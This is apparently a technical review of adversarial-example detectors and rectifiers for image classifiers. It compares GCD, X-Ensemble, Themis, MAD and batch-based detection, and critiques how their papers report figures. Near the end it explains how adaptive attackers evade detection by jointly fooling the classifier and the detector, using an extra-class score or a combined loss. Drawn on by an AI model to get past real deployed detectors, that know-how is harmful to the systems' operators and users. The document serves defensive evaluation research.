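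Training the detector on one L∞ attack helped it detect another, and the same was true of L2 attacks, but training on attacks in one norm did not help it detect attacks in the other. The score of 0.39 is worse than guessing because the detector ranked benign images as more suspicious than PGD images. This would follow from the boundary argument if PGD pushed images deeper into a class than benign images usually lie.

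PGD closely resembles FGSM, and CW and DDN resemble DeepFool, so these are new attacks only in a weak sense. The one-pixel attack, which in this test could change three pixels by any amount, is a harder case. X-Ensemble's AUC on it was 0.83, and 0.72 when the attack came from the substitute model. PixelDefend, a competing defence built on a statistical model of ordinary images, scored 0.81 and 0.70, so X-Ensemble's advantage on this unfamiliar kind of attack was only 0.02.

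### Detection by erasing and restoring

Detectors can also work without gradients. Zuo and Zeng built one, Themis, on their finding that randomly erasing pixels and inpainting them usually defeats L2 attacks. Themis makes 11 copies of the image, erasing a different random 10% of the pixels in each and inpainting the gaps. The protected classifier computes class probabilities for the original and the 11 restored copies, and a small second classifier uses them to decide whether the image is adversarial. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the second classifier takes 120 probabilities as input.

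The Themis paper reports detection rates together with false-alarm rates, which is more useful than an AUC. On CIFAR-10 images classified by a 32-layer network, the better version of Themis caught at least 99.2% of CW images and 99.8% of DeepFool images, and falsely flagged 0.9% of benign images. On ImageNet, it caught about 99% of CW images and 95.0% of DeepFool images, and falsely flagged 2.7% of benign images.

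These tests included CW at confidence settings κ of 0, 0.4 and 1, and the detection rate did not drop as κ rose. But κ is a margin between two raw scores, and an image with a margin of 1 is still close to the boundary. Themis also targets only L2 attacks, so its results can't be compared with GCD's on FGSM or PGD.

### Rectifiers that edit the regions behind a wrong label

Li and colleagues do not clearly test GCD's rectifier on its own. They describe the main accuracy table as the rectifier's results in the text, but as the whole module's results in the heading. They also tuned the masking setting α separately for untargeted and targeted attacks (0.65 and 0.70 on CIFAR-10, 0.45 and 0.35 on ImageNet), although a defender would not normally know which kind of attack was used.

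Clearer tests come from rectifiers designed to run after any detector. In *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques*, Kao, Chen and colleagues (2022) assumed a perfect detector and gave the rectifier only adversarial images. They tried two explainable AI (XAI) methods, which show which parts of an input led to a label.

Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse heat map of the regions that support a label. The rectifier finds the regions that support the wrong label and either deletes a random share of their pixels or replaces them with pixels from a blurred copy of the image. It repeats this several times and picks the final label from the collected predictions.

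The other method, iGOS, gives every pixel a mask value M between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values by gradient descent to lower the network's score for the wrong label. The repaired image is a blend:

repaired pixel = M × adversarial pixel + (1 − M) × blurred pixel

With M = 0.7, a pixel that is 0.9 in the adversarial image and 0.5 in the blurred copy becomes 0.78. The original iGOS includes penalties that keep the mask smooth and the altered area small. Kao and colleagues removed them because they wanted to find individual pixels. They decided when to stop the process by how far the wrong label's probability had fallen. In some runs they compressed the image as a JPEG first.

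They compared these methods with four simpler ones that need no explanation of the label: an autoencoder (a network trained to rebuild clean images), JPEG compression, blurring the whole image, and deleting random pixels. The attacks were CW and both L2 and L∞ versions of FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start. On CIFAR-10 the shares of adversarial images that regained the right label were:

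| Attack | Autoencoder | Blur everything | iGOS | JPEG, then iGOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L2 | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.470 | 0.422 |
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.455 | 0.279 | 0.581 | 0.512 |
| BIM, L2 | 0.446 | 0.271 | 0.616 | 0.576 |
| BIM, L∞ | 0.617 | 0.322 | 0.712 | 0.729 |
| PGD, L2 | 0.582 | 0.254 | 0.695 | 0.661 |
| PGD, L∞ | 0.624 | 0.271 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| CW, L2 | 0.731 | 0.277 | 0.872 | 0.936 |

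JPEG compression alone recovered 0% to 40% of these images, and random deletion recovered 12% to 25%. iGOS recovered 85% to 97% on MNIST and 50% to 87% on ImageNet, where the autoencoder recovered more on three of the seven attacks. Applying JPEG compression before iGOS recovered more images than any of the four simpler methods on every ImageNet attack.

Kao and colleagues don't state how many images they tested, but their figures suggest small samples. For CW on CIFAR-10, eight of the ten methods' success rates equal multiples of 1/47 after rounding. If the sample was 47 images, the best rate of 0.936 means 44 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.98. Most of the ImageNet figures are consistent with samples of fewer than 30 images.

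The pilot test of GCD's masking did not compare guided masks with random ones, and this experiment comes close to doing so. On CIFAR-10, deleting pixels in the Grad-CAM regions recovered between 14% and 33% of the images, not much more than random deletion did. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods may have deleted different numbers of pixels and Grad-CAM's heat map is coarser than a pixel-by-pixel gradient. The choice of pixels clearly mattered with iGOS, which used the same kind of blurring as the whole-image method but recovered two to three times as many images.

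### Attacking the flagged image again

The iGOS mask works by lowering the score of the wrong label. Morimoto and colleagues lower that score directly by running an ordinary attack on the flagged image until its label changes, and then they keep the new label.

Their reasoning starts from an attack that finds the smallest successful change δ to an image x. The result sits just past the boundary, so a slightly smaller change would have failed:

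F(x + (1 − μ)δ) = F(x), for some small μ above 0

The rectifier doesn't know the original image x or the perturbation δ. But if the decision boundary is nearly flat and no third class is close, the shortest path out of the wrong class leads back into the right one, so an attack designed to find a short path should restore the label. One version of the rectifier computes the FGSM gradient once and moves along it in at most 1,000 small steps, stopping when the label changes. Two others use BIM and DeepFool. None of the three needs training.

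Morimoto and colleagues tested all three versions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against seven untargeted attacks, with 1,000 images for each combination. The success rates ranged from 0.911 to 1.000. The lowest were on CIFAR-10 against LocalSearch, an attack that uses only the classifier's confidence scores and changes a few pixels drastically.

On CIFAR-10, the FGSM version of the rectifier needed an average L2 change of only 0.0028 to undo a CW attack and 0.0061 to undo an FGSM attack. The FGSM attack's changes were seven times as large as CW's, but undoing them took only about twice as large a change. These FGSM images evidently also ended close to the decision boundary, so the near-perfect scores are little evidence of how the rectifier would perform against an FGSM attack with a fixed, larger step.

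The DeepFool version of the rectifier moved CW images almost exactly backwards along the attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.978 (1 would be exactly backwards, 0 a right angle). For LocalSearch images the similarity was below 0.01, yet the rectifier still restored 91% of the labels, which undoing the attacker's change can't explain. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that such images lie in small regions of the wrong class that bulge into the right one, so that many directions lead back. They also found that adding random noise to 25 copies of an image and taking a vote restored 82% of CW labels on CIFAR-10 at the best noise level, but only 17% of LocalSearch labels.

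The assumption about third classes can fail under targeted attacks. When FGSM aimed for the class that the classifier had ranked second, the rectifier's success rate on CIFAR-10 was about 0.96. When FGSM aimed for the fifth-ranked class, the rate fell to 0.122, because the nearest decision boundary from such a distant class often leads into another wrong class. The rectifier did much better on CW images aimed at the fifth-ranked class, with a success rate of about 0.85 to 0.88, because the changes to those images were far smaller.

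Morimoto and colleagues also set their results beside the best iGOS results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Best iGOS version | Re-attack with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.581 | 0.990 |
| BIM, L2 | 0.616 | 0.997 |
| BIM, L∞ | 0.729 | 1.000 |
| CW, L2 | 0.936 | 1.000 |

The iGOS figures come from the earlier paper, which used different test images and trained networks. For CW, the gap might amount to three images out of 47. The gaps for FGSM and BIM are too wide for small samples to explain, although differences in the attacks or classifiers may account for part of them.

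### False alarms

Both of these rectifiers rely on the detector being right. Kao and colleagues also applied their Grad-CAM edits to a few original images and found that blurring did less harm than deletion, but they considered false alarms out of scope.

When the detector wrongly flags a correctly labelled benign image, re-attacking almost always gives the image a wrong label. When Morimoto and colleagues combined their method with a detector that passed 86.6% of benign CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy on benign images was also 86.6%.

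Limiting the size of the repair might prevent most of this damage. The FGSM version needed an average change of 0.0028 to move a CW image back across the decision boundary, whereas CW itself needed 0.157 to move a benign image across it. A rectifier with a limit of 0.02, for example, would leave many benign images alone, but it would also fail to repair many LocalSearch images, which needed 0.035 on average. Morimoto and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit.

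### Masking every image

*A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents MAD, which avoids false alarms by having no detector. MAD divides every image into small squares and blacks out each square with a fixed probability, usually three quarters. It does not use gradients to choose the squares. The classifier is trained on masked images, and in use it labels 20 differently masked copies of each input and takes a majority vote.

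MAD masks three quarters of each picture, but its training and vote make up for most of the lost accuracy. An ordinary VGG16 network labelled 84.18% of benign CIFAR-10 images correctly. With MAD, a single masked copy gave 75.89%, and the vote raised this to 82.65%. Accuracy on benign images therefore fell by about 1.5 percentage points, far less than the 13% of benign images that the detector in the re-attack test sent to be mislabelled. Transforming every image need not greatly reduce accuracy if the classifier is trained on transformed images, although MAD requires 20 classifications per image.

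Higher masking rates improved protection up to a point but reduced accuracy on benign images. Raising the rate from one third to four fifths increased accuracy against one L∞ version of PGD from 65.37% to 88.26%, but lowered it on benign images from 85.31% to 76.14%. Xu and colleagues chose three quarters as a compromise.

Xu and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box because the attacks used the trained network's parameters. However, they aimed the attacks at that network with the masking switched off, so in effect they tested an attacker unaware of the masking. They left attacks designed around the masking to future work.

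### Which images enter a test

MAD labelled 91.28% of CW images correctly, compared with 82.65% of benign ones. The CW figure is higher because Xu and colleagues attacked only images that the network had already labelled correctly, which excluded the hard images that lower the benign figure. If the network had labelled 84% of all test images correctly before the attack, 91.28% of those would be about 77% of the test set.

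Their attacked sets also included images on which the attack had failed. In one FGSM test, the network without masking still classified 33.02% of the attacked images correctly, and masking raised this to 81.05%. If masking kept all of the 33.02% correct, it corrected about 72% of the images on which the attack had succeeded.

Zuo and Zeng, like Morimoto and colleagues, kept only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. This is a sensible way to measure whether a rectifier can undo an attack, since a failed attack leaves nothing to undo. But failed attacks also reach the detector, which may flag them too.

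An invented example shows how much this could matter. A transfer attacker submits 100 images, and 40 fool the classifier, about the same share as in Goodfellow and colleagues' transfer test. The detector flags 80% of both the successful and the failed attacks. A re-attack rectifier then restores the correct label for 95% of the flagged images that had fooled the classifier, which corrects about 30 of the 40. The detector also flags 48 of the 60 failed attacks, and the rectifier changes their correct labels to wrong ones, so only 12 stay correct. The defended system classifies about 42 images correctly, compared with 60 for the undefended classifier.

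## End-to-end tests on mixed benign and adversarial images

An end-to-end test runs the whole pipeline and counts how many images it labels correctly. The result depends on how many of the incoming images are adversarial, so the same defence can raise accuracy in one system and lower it in another.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Let π be the share of incoming images that are adversarial. Each of the four paths contributes the share of images that take it, multiplied by the accuracy on that path:

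accuracy = (1 − π) × [(1 − f) × a + f × b] + π × [(1 − d) × m + d × r]

The detector flags a fraction *f* of the benign images and a fraction *d* of the adversarial images. The classifier correctly labels a fraction *a* of the benign images that are not flagged and a fraction *m* of the adversarial images that are not flagged. After rectification, the label is correct for a fraction *b* of the flagged benign images and a fraction *r* of the flagged adversarial images.

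In an invented example, a = 95%, f = 5%, b = 86%, d = 95% and r = 80%, and missed attacks always get a wrong label (m = 0). The first bracket is then 0.9455 and the second is 0.76. An undefended classifier would correctly classify 95% of the benign images and none of the adversarial ones.

| Adversarial share π | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Share of flagged images that are adversarial |
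|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.9% | 94.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 94.1% | 94.4% | 16% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 92.7% | 68% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 85.3% | 95% |

The last column depends heavily on the base rate of attacks, π. At π = 1%, 10,000 incoming images include 100 adversarial and 9,900 benign ones. The detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, so it flags 95 adversarial images and 495 benign ones. The rectifier therefore receives about five benign images for every adversarial one.

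A defence is worth having, by this count, once the labels it saves outnumber the ones it spoils. If it lowers benign accuracy by c and raises adversarial accuracy by g, the two balance at

π = c / (c + g)

In the example, c is 0.0045 and g is 0.76, so the defence improves overall accuracy once π exceeds about 0.6%. The threshold is much higher for a rectifier that repairs more attacks but misclassifies every benign image the detector flags. With r = 95% and b = 0, which roughly describes the re-attack method, c is 0.0475 and g is 0.9025, so the defence improves overall accuracy only when more than 5% of the images are adversarial.

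This count gives all mistakes equal weight. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, g gets 100 times the weight, and the first break-even point falls from 0.6% to about 0.006%. A bank that reads cheques might reasonably accept many small errors to stop one fraud.

The example also assumes that the classifier would have been right on 95% of the benign images that the detector flags. The real figure is probably lower for a gradient-based detector, because benign images close to the decision boundary are the most likely both to be flagged and to be misclassified. If the classifier would have been right on only 86% of them, the false alarms would not reduce accuracy.

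### Choosing what to report

An AUC doesn't determine the values in the formula, because f and d depend on the chosen threshold, and b and r depend on the rectifier.

A test set that is half adversarial measures the whole pipeline, but at a base rate that few systems will encounter, and it gives very little weight to false alarms. In the example, raising f from 5% to 20% would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point at π = 50% and by only about 1.3 points at π = 1%. But with a re-attack rectifier, the same change would lower accuracy by about 7 points at π = 50% and 14 at π = 1%.

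Averaging accuracy over benign and adversarial images can also hide a failed defence. At π = 1%, a pipeline that fails on every attack can still have an accuracy of 94%. Reporting the two accuracies separately avoids this, and because the formula is linear in π, readers can calculate the average for their own base rate. The false-alarm rate should also be reported, using a threshold fixed on separate benign images before the test begins, so that testers can't choose whichever threshold suits each attack.

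An average over several attacks can mislead too, because the attacker picks the attack. Suppose two attacks each defeat a pipeline on 30% of images. The average accuracy is 70%, and so is the accuracy under the worse attack. But if the two sets of images don't overlap, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60% of images. Worst-case accuracy per image, which counts an image as safe only if every attack on it fails, is then 40%.

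Random masking complicates this measure because the same adversarial image can get a different label each time. If the rectifier has an independent 80% chance of being right on each attempt, a test that submits each image once would record 80% accuracy, but an attacker who submits the same image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success.

### GCD and X-Ensemble against an unaware attacker

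Wang et al. and Li et al. both report benign accuracy separately from accuracy on each attack. Neither paper gives a false-alarm rate or a worst case per image. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 and the 20 ImageNet classes. The figures for the undefended classifier are the same in both papers.

| Images | CIFAR-10, no defence | X-Ensemble | GCD | ImageNet, no defence | X-Ensemble | GCD |
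|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| FGSM | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| PGD, untargeted | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| PGD, targeted | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| DeepFool | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| CW, untargeted | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| CW, targeted | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
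| DDN, untargeted | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| DDN, targeted | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

On DeepFool images, X-Ensemble raises accuracy from 0.00 to 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.01 to 0.75 on ImageNet, but it lowers benign accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on ImageNet. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if DeepFool images make up more than about 5% of the input on CIFAR-10, or more than between 7% and 8% on ImageNet. If 1% of CIFAR-10 images were DeepFool attacks, the undefended classifier would be right on 85.1% of images and X-Ensemble on 81.9%.

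The accuracy lost on benign images also gives a lower bound on the false-alarm rate. Benign images that pass the detector keep their labels, so the loss comes entirely from flagged images. X-Ensemble must therefore have flagged at least about 4% of benign CIFAR-10 images and 6% of benign ImageNet images. The true rates are probably higher, because some flagged images will have kept the right label.

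X-Ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 averages 0.65 over the eight attacks. An attacker who used only untargeted PGD would lower it to 0.41, and one who tried several attacks on each image might lower it further.

Wang and colleagues' claim that X-Ensemble beats all its rivals against the unaware attacker holds for their ImageNet results but not for the others. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend did better on targeted CW and on both versions of DDN, by 1 to 5 points. The comparison with adversarial training is also weak because, to save time, they fine-tuned the adversarially trained models for only 15 passes through the training data.

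The comparison with total variance minimisation on ImageNet is more informative because that method has no detector. It came within 1 to 5 points of X-Ensemble on all five L2 attacks, but scored only 0.75 on benign images, against X-Ensemble's 0.89. Most of X-Ensemble's advantage therefore comes from leaving benign images unaltered, which is the purpose of detecting first.

### Checking GCD's figures

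Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that GCD recovers the right label for up to 99% of L2 adversarial images on MNIST, 89% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on ImageNet. The highest L2 figures in their results table are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.83. For CIFAR-10, the text beside the table gives more than 74% in one place and 88% in another.

A different denominator could explain most of the gap. If the abstract counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, the table's figures have to be divided by the classifier's benign accuracy. This gives 0.89 for CIFAR-10 (0.75/0.84, using the benign accuracy that Li and colleagues give in the text), 0.87 for ImageNet (0.83/0.95), and 0.98 for MNIST, where the claimed figure is 99%. The higher figures might also come from tests of the rectifier alone. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the table's lower figures are the right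 ones to use for the whole pipeline.

A bigger problem is that the table's MNIST column probably contains Fashion-MNIST results. Its 45 figures for the undefended classifier and four rival defences match those Wang and colleagues print for Fashion-MNIST, except for one that differs by 0.01. Pictures of digits and of clothing would not give such similar results by chance. The undefended classifier also scores 0.92 on benign images in the table, whereas Li and colleagues put its MNIST accuracy at 99.17% in the text. If the column is mislabelled, the paper has no end-to-end results for MNIST.

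There is a similar puzzle about ImageNet, where Li and colleagues say they defended ResNet-152 and Wang and colleagues name VGG16, a much shallower network. Yet their undefended accuracies match on benign images and on all eight attacks, so one of the papers probably names the wrong network. Wang and colleagues dropped one sub-detector for ImageNet because of a code problem with ResNet-152, which would only have mattered if ResNet-152 was the classifier under attack.

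The two research teams overlap, so sharing baselines is not improper in itself, but it means that the two papers do not independently confirm each other. It also makes GCD's detector results hard to connect with its end-to-end results. The undefended ImageNet classifier is right on 27% of FGSM images in the detector table but 44% in the end-to-end table, so the attacks or the classifiers must have changed between the two tests.

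If the table covers the whole pipeline, as its heading indicates, GCD shows that a detector can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. Its detector had an AUC of at least 0.98 against every attack on ImageNet, but benign accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.86, so GCD must have flagged at least about 9% of benign images. GCD flags an image whenever its detector puts the chance of an attack above 50%. Li and colleagues could have looked for a higher threshold, which might have kept most of the detections with far fewer false alarms.

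### X-Ensemble against a transfer attacker

Transferred attacks often fail, so the undefended classifier labels many of the adversarial images correctly. To account for this, Wang and colleagues built a test set for each attack in which half of the images fooled the target classifier and half did not. The undefended classifier therefore scores exactly 0.50 on every attack, which makes results easy to compare across attacks.

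On CIFAR-10, X-Ensemble scored 0.77 or 0.78 on the five L2 attacks, 0.66 on untargeted PGD and 0.63 on targeted PGD. PixelDefend did better on both PGD attacks, with 0.70 and 0.73 respectively. On ImageNet, X-Ensemble scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on every attack.

On CIFAR-10 images from FGSM, X-Ensemble scored 0.43, which is worse than having no defence. The other four defences scored between 0.27 and 0.41. X-Ensemble's detector had an AUC of 0.98 on transferred FGSM images that fooled the classifier, so its low score probably came from the rectifier, which must have replaced many correct labels with wrong ones.

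The score on a balanced set is (s + k) / 2, where s is the share of successful attacks that the pipeline corrects and k is the share of failed attacks whose labels stay correct. For FGSM, s + k is 0.86, so k is at most 0.86. X-Ensemble therefore made at least 14% of the classifier's correct labels wrong, even if it corrected none of the successful attacks. If it corrected 30% of them, it made 44% of the correct labels wrong.

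The same equation shows a drawback of the balanced set, since the score gives only the sum of s and k. For untargeted CW the score is 0.78, so s + k is 1.56. X-Ensemble could have corrected 56% of the successful attacks and spoiled none of the failed ones, or corrected all of the successful attacks and spoiled 44% of the failed ones. These two cases give different accuracies when the mix changes. If only 20% of transferred attacks succeed in practice, the undefended classifier is right on 80% of them, while X-Ensemble would be right on 91% in the first case and 65% in the second.

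The truth presumably lies between these extremes, but a single score for the balanced set can't show whether X-Ensemble would help or harm in that situation. Wang and colleagues could have answered this by reporting s, k and the rate at which the attacks transferred. The lower that rate is, the more k matters in practice.

### Re-attack joined to a detector

Morimoto and colleagues tested their re-attack rectifier behind an existing detector, A²D ("attack as defense"). A²D attacks each incoming image and measures how much effort it takes to change the label. Adversarial images near a decision boundary change label quickly, while most benign images take longer. A²D flags an image if the effort is unusually small compared with known benign images.

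The detector and the rectifier therefore both rely on the image being close to the boundary. An image well past the boundary is harder for both, so they are likely to fail on the same images.

Morimoto and colleagues tried four attacks inside the detector: two versions of BIM, JSMA (which changes the most influential pixels one after another), and a decision-based attack (DBA) that uses only the classifier's labels. They then tested each pipeline on images from FGSM, BIM, JSMA and CW. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results when the rectifier uses DeepFool, with averages over all four attacks.

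| Attack inside the detector | Benign images right | Attacks detected, average | Attacks right at the end, average | FGSM detected | FGSM right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.890 | 0.812 | 0.639 |
| BIM, L2 | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.895 | 0.834 | 0.655 |
| JSMA | 0.857 | 0.953 | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.676 |
| DBA | 0.964 | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.524 | 0.427 |

With every detector, benign accuracy equals the share of benign images that the detector passes, so the test must have used only benign images that the classifier already labelled correctly. On a full test set, the classifier's mistakes on benign images would lower these figures further.

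Morimoto and colleagues point out that with the DBA detector, the rectifier corrected on average 96% of the attacks it received (0.745 out of 0.775), and they conclude that re-attacking doesn't degrade the detector's performance. The rate was lower for FGSM. Across the four detectors, the rectifier corrected only about 79% to 81% of the flagged FGSM images. In the test of the rectifier alone, DeepFool re-attacks corrected 99.1% of FGSM images on CIFAR-10. The end-to-end test used different classifiers and the A²D paper's attack set-up, so its FGSM images may have gone further past the decision boundary.

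Which detector is better depends on π, the share of images that are adversarial. The JSMA detector scores 0.904 on attacks, against 0.745 for DBA, but it spoils 14.3% of benign images, compared with 3.6% for DBA. The two weighted sums are equal at π = 40%, and below that the DBA pipeline gives more correct labels overall. A test on equal numbers of benign and adversarial images would therefore favour the JSMA detector, which is the wrong choice for almost any real system.

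The DBA pipeline breaks even with no defence when about 5% of images are adversarial, and the JSMA pipeline when about 14% are. On ImageNet, results on adversarial images were better, averaging between 0.953 and 0.982, but benign accuracy was only 0.865 to 0.886, and the break-even points are between about 11% and 12%.

### Detecting whole batches

*One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, ICML 2025) describes a newer defence that judges images in groups instead of one at a time. It sends groups that look benign straight to the classifier and groups that look adversarial through a denoiser. The details and figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, titled *DDAD* (2025).

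The detector compares a batch of incoming images with a batch of images known to be benign. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two images are. For benign images x and incoming images z, the detector averages the following quantity over pairs of different positions i and j:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − k(xᵢ, zⱼ) − k(zᵢ, xⱼ)

If both batches come from the same source, images are as similar across the batches as within them, and the result is close to 0. If, for example, the similarity is 0.9 within each batch but 0.5 across them, the result is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues base the kernel partly on features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, and they train the kernel to separate benign from adversarial batches as reliably as possible. On CIFAR-10 they set the threshold at 0.5, so the batch in this example would go to the denoiser.

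The denoiser is a neural network trained on adversarial images with extra random noise. It is trained to produce images that the detector can't distinguish from benign ones and that the classifier labels correctly. It cleans the whole image rather than masking suspect pixels.

Most tests used batches of 100 images that were either all benign or all adversarial. Accuracy was 94.16% on benign CIFAR-10 batches. Against a transfer attacker using PGD with gradients averaged over repeated random runs, accuracy was 80% to 82% across all four substitute networks. For CW, it was 81% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues do not report undefended accuracy for these transferred attacks, so it is unclear how much the defence helped. The 93% is so close to the benign accuracy that those CW images may rarely have fooled even the undefended classifier.

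### Batches that contain both kinds

All images in a batch take the same path, so in a mixed batch either the adversarial images reach the classifier without denoising or the benign ones go through the denoiser too.

The MMD also becomes much less sensitive when a batch is mixed. It measures the squared distance between the average features of the two batches. If a share p of the incoming batch is adversarial, its average moves only a fraction p of the way from the benign average to the adversarial one. The squared distance is therefore

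MMD² for the mixed batch = p² × MMD² for a fully adversarial batch

When half the images are adversarial (p = 50%), the signal is a quarter of its full strength. It falls to one hundredth at p = 10%, and to one ten-thousandth with one adversarial image in a batch of 100, which is far too small to distinguish from chance variation between batches.

Zhang and colleagues tested mixed batches on CIFAR-10, using images from an attack designed against the whole pipeline. As the adversarial share rose from zero, accuracy over the whole batch dropped from over 90% to about 80%. From a share of 30% onwards, it declined slowly to about 70%. They explain, as the formula suggests, that batches with few adversarial images pass as clean, while batches with many go to the denoiser. They also report that the defence still outperformed competing defences on mixed batches.

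Accuracy over the whole batch is hard to interpret when few of the images are adversarial. If 10% are adversarial and all of them fool the classifier, a classifier with 94.16% accuracy on the rest still scores 84.7% overall. An overall accuracy between 80% and 90% can therefore occur without any protection. Separate accuracies for the benign and adversarial images in each batch would show how much the defence helped.

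The theory behind the method has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with two classes, that the error rate on adversarial data is at most the error rate on benign data plus a measure of the difference between the two distributions. An attacker who makes this difference small enough to escape detection can therefore cause only a small rise in errors. This is a good argument when every image in the batch is adversarial, but for a mixed batch the bound applies to the average error over the batch. An attacker may need only one image to succeed, and one success among 100 images raises the average error by one percentage point, which the bound permits.

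For systems that receive images one at a time, Zhang and colleagues suggest holding them in a queue until there are enough for a batch, for example 50. In their tests, benign accuracy became stable only at batch sizes of about 100. A queue that serves many users would also mix their images, so an attacker could hide one adversarial image among other people's benign ones. To disrupt the service, an attacker could instead fill the queue with adversarial images, which would send everyone else's images through the denoiser. Zhang and colleagues also propose using the method to clean a dataset before training on it. No one has to wait for an answer there, but a few adversarial images scattered through a large dataset would be just as hard to detect.

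## Attacks by the designers on their own pipelines

GCD, X-Ensemble and GraphRectify were also tested by their own designers, who used adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the defence. A successful attack shows that the defence has a weakness, but a failed one may mean that the defence is strong or that the designers searched poorly for adversarial images, and which of these is true can't be told from the success rate alone.

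### Attacking the classifier and detector together

To evade detection, an adaptive attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector with the same image. Gradient attacks optimise a single function, so the attacker first has to combine the two models.

One method treats the pair as a single classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. Wang and colleagues give a formula for it, which they take from a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner on breaking detectors. Let F₁(x), …, F_L(x) be the classifier's scores for its L classes. Let D(x) be a detector score that is positive if the detector flags the image and negative if it passes it. The combined classifier keeps the L scores and adds one more:

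extra score = (D(x) + 1) × the largest of F₁(x), …, F_L(x)

As long as the largest score is positive, the combined classifier picks the extra class when D(x) is positive and one of the original L classes when D(x) is negative. An ordinary targeted attack on the combined classifier, aimed at one of those L classes, then has to fool both models.

For example, suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier gives "cat" a score of 6 and "dog" a score of 7. If D(x) is 0.2, the extra score is 1.2 × 7 = 8.4 and the combined answer is "adversarial". The attacker keeps altering the picture until D(x) falls to −0.1, which lowers the extra score to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the answer becomes "dog".

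The other method adds the two losses. Vashagh and Razavi-Far look for the change, within a fixed limit, that maximises

classifier's loss for the right label − detector's loss for the answer "benign"

The first term increases with the classifier's confidence in a wrong label, and the second decreases with the detector's confidence that the image is benign. This version does not require a target class.

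### GCD's results

Li and colleagues used the extra-class method for targeted attacks. For untargeted attacks they used a separate search, which their earlier paper on GRED describes as having two stages and the GCD paper as using a combined loss. The success rates, which count only images that got a wrong label without being flagged, were:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
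| FGSM, untargeted | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.0% |
| DeepFool, untargeted | 28.6% | 73.4% | 8.7% |
| PGD, untargeted | 26.3% | 14.3% | 42.5% |
| CW, untargeted | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| DDN, untargeted | 94.1% | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| PGD, targeted | 43.7% | 46.3% | 48.5% |
| CW, targeted | 47.1% | 32.1% | 1.5% |
| DDN, targeted | 39.2% | 100.0% | 32.6% |

Without a detector, every attack except FGSM succeeded on at least 94.5% of images, so GCD clearly made these particular attacks less effective. Li and colleagues count any attack with a success rate below 50% as a failure. By this rule, GCD fails only three of the 24 tests and has "full success" on ImageNet. But targeted PGD got a wrong label past the detector on 48.5% of the ImageNet images, and few people would call a defence secure if an attack succeeded that often.

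The true error rate is probably higher, because these figures leave out images that GCD flags and then relabels wrongly. If the detector flagged all the other targeted PGD images on ImageNet, and the rectifier got 80.7% of them right, as it did against an unaware attacker, GCD would mislabel another 10% of the images, bringing the total to about 58%.

### Larger changes and longer searches

Li and colleagues argue that the three attacks above 50% were not real successes either, because they needed larger changes or too much computing time. The average L2 sizes were:

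| Attack | Without detector | With GCD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, untargeted, MNIST | 0.787 | 10.252 | 13.0 |
| DeepFool, untargeted, CIFAR-10 | 0.291 | 0.652 | 2.2 |
| DDN, targeted, CIFAR-10 | 0.450 | 0.618 | 1.4 |

The argument works for MNIST. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an L2 change of 10.252 spread evenly over them would shift each by 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, which anyone would notice.

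It is much weaker for CIFAR-10, where the same calculation gives a shift per value of about 0.012 for DeepFool and 0.011 for DDN, or about three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Li and colleagues print an example from the DeepFool attack and say that people can easily see the noise. They may be right, since a real attack changes some pixels more than others. But the FGSM attack used to test X-Ensemble shifts each value by 0.031, nearly three times as much, and Wang and colleagues treat the results as ordinary adversarial examples.

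Li and colleagues accept that targeted DDN made only very small changes to the images, but they point to its computing time. Attacking 10,000 images took about 40 hours with the detector, compared with one hour without it, or about 14 seconds per image instead of 0.4. They consider this time unacceptable for a huge dataset, but an attacker may have only one target, such as a stop sign.

### Signs of a failed search

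CW, DDN and DeepFool set no fixed limit on the size of the change, so a good enough search should succeed on almost every image, whatever the defence. If necessary, the attacker could turn a picture of a cat into an ordinary picture of a dog. The 1.5% success rate for targeted CW on ImageNet is therefore a sign that the search failed. For these attacks, the size of the change needed is a better measure of the defence than the success rate.

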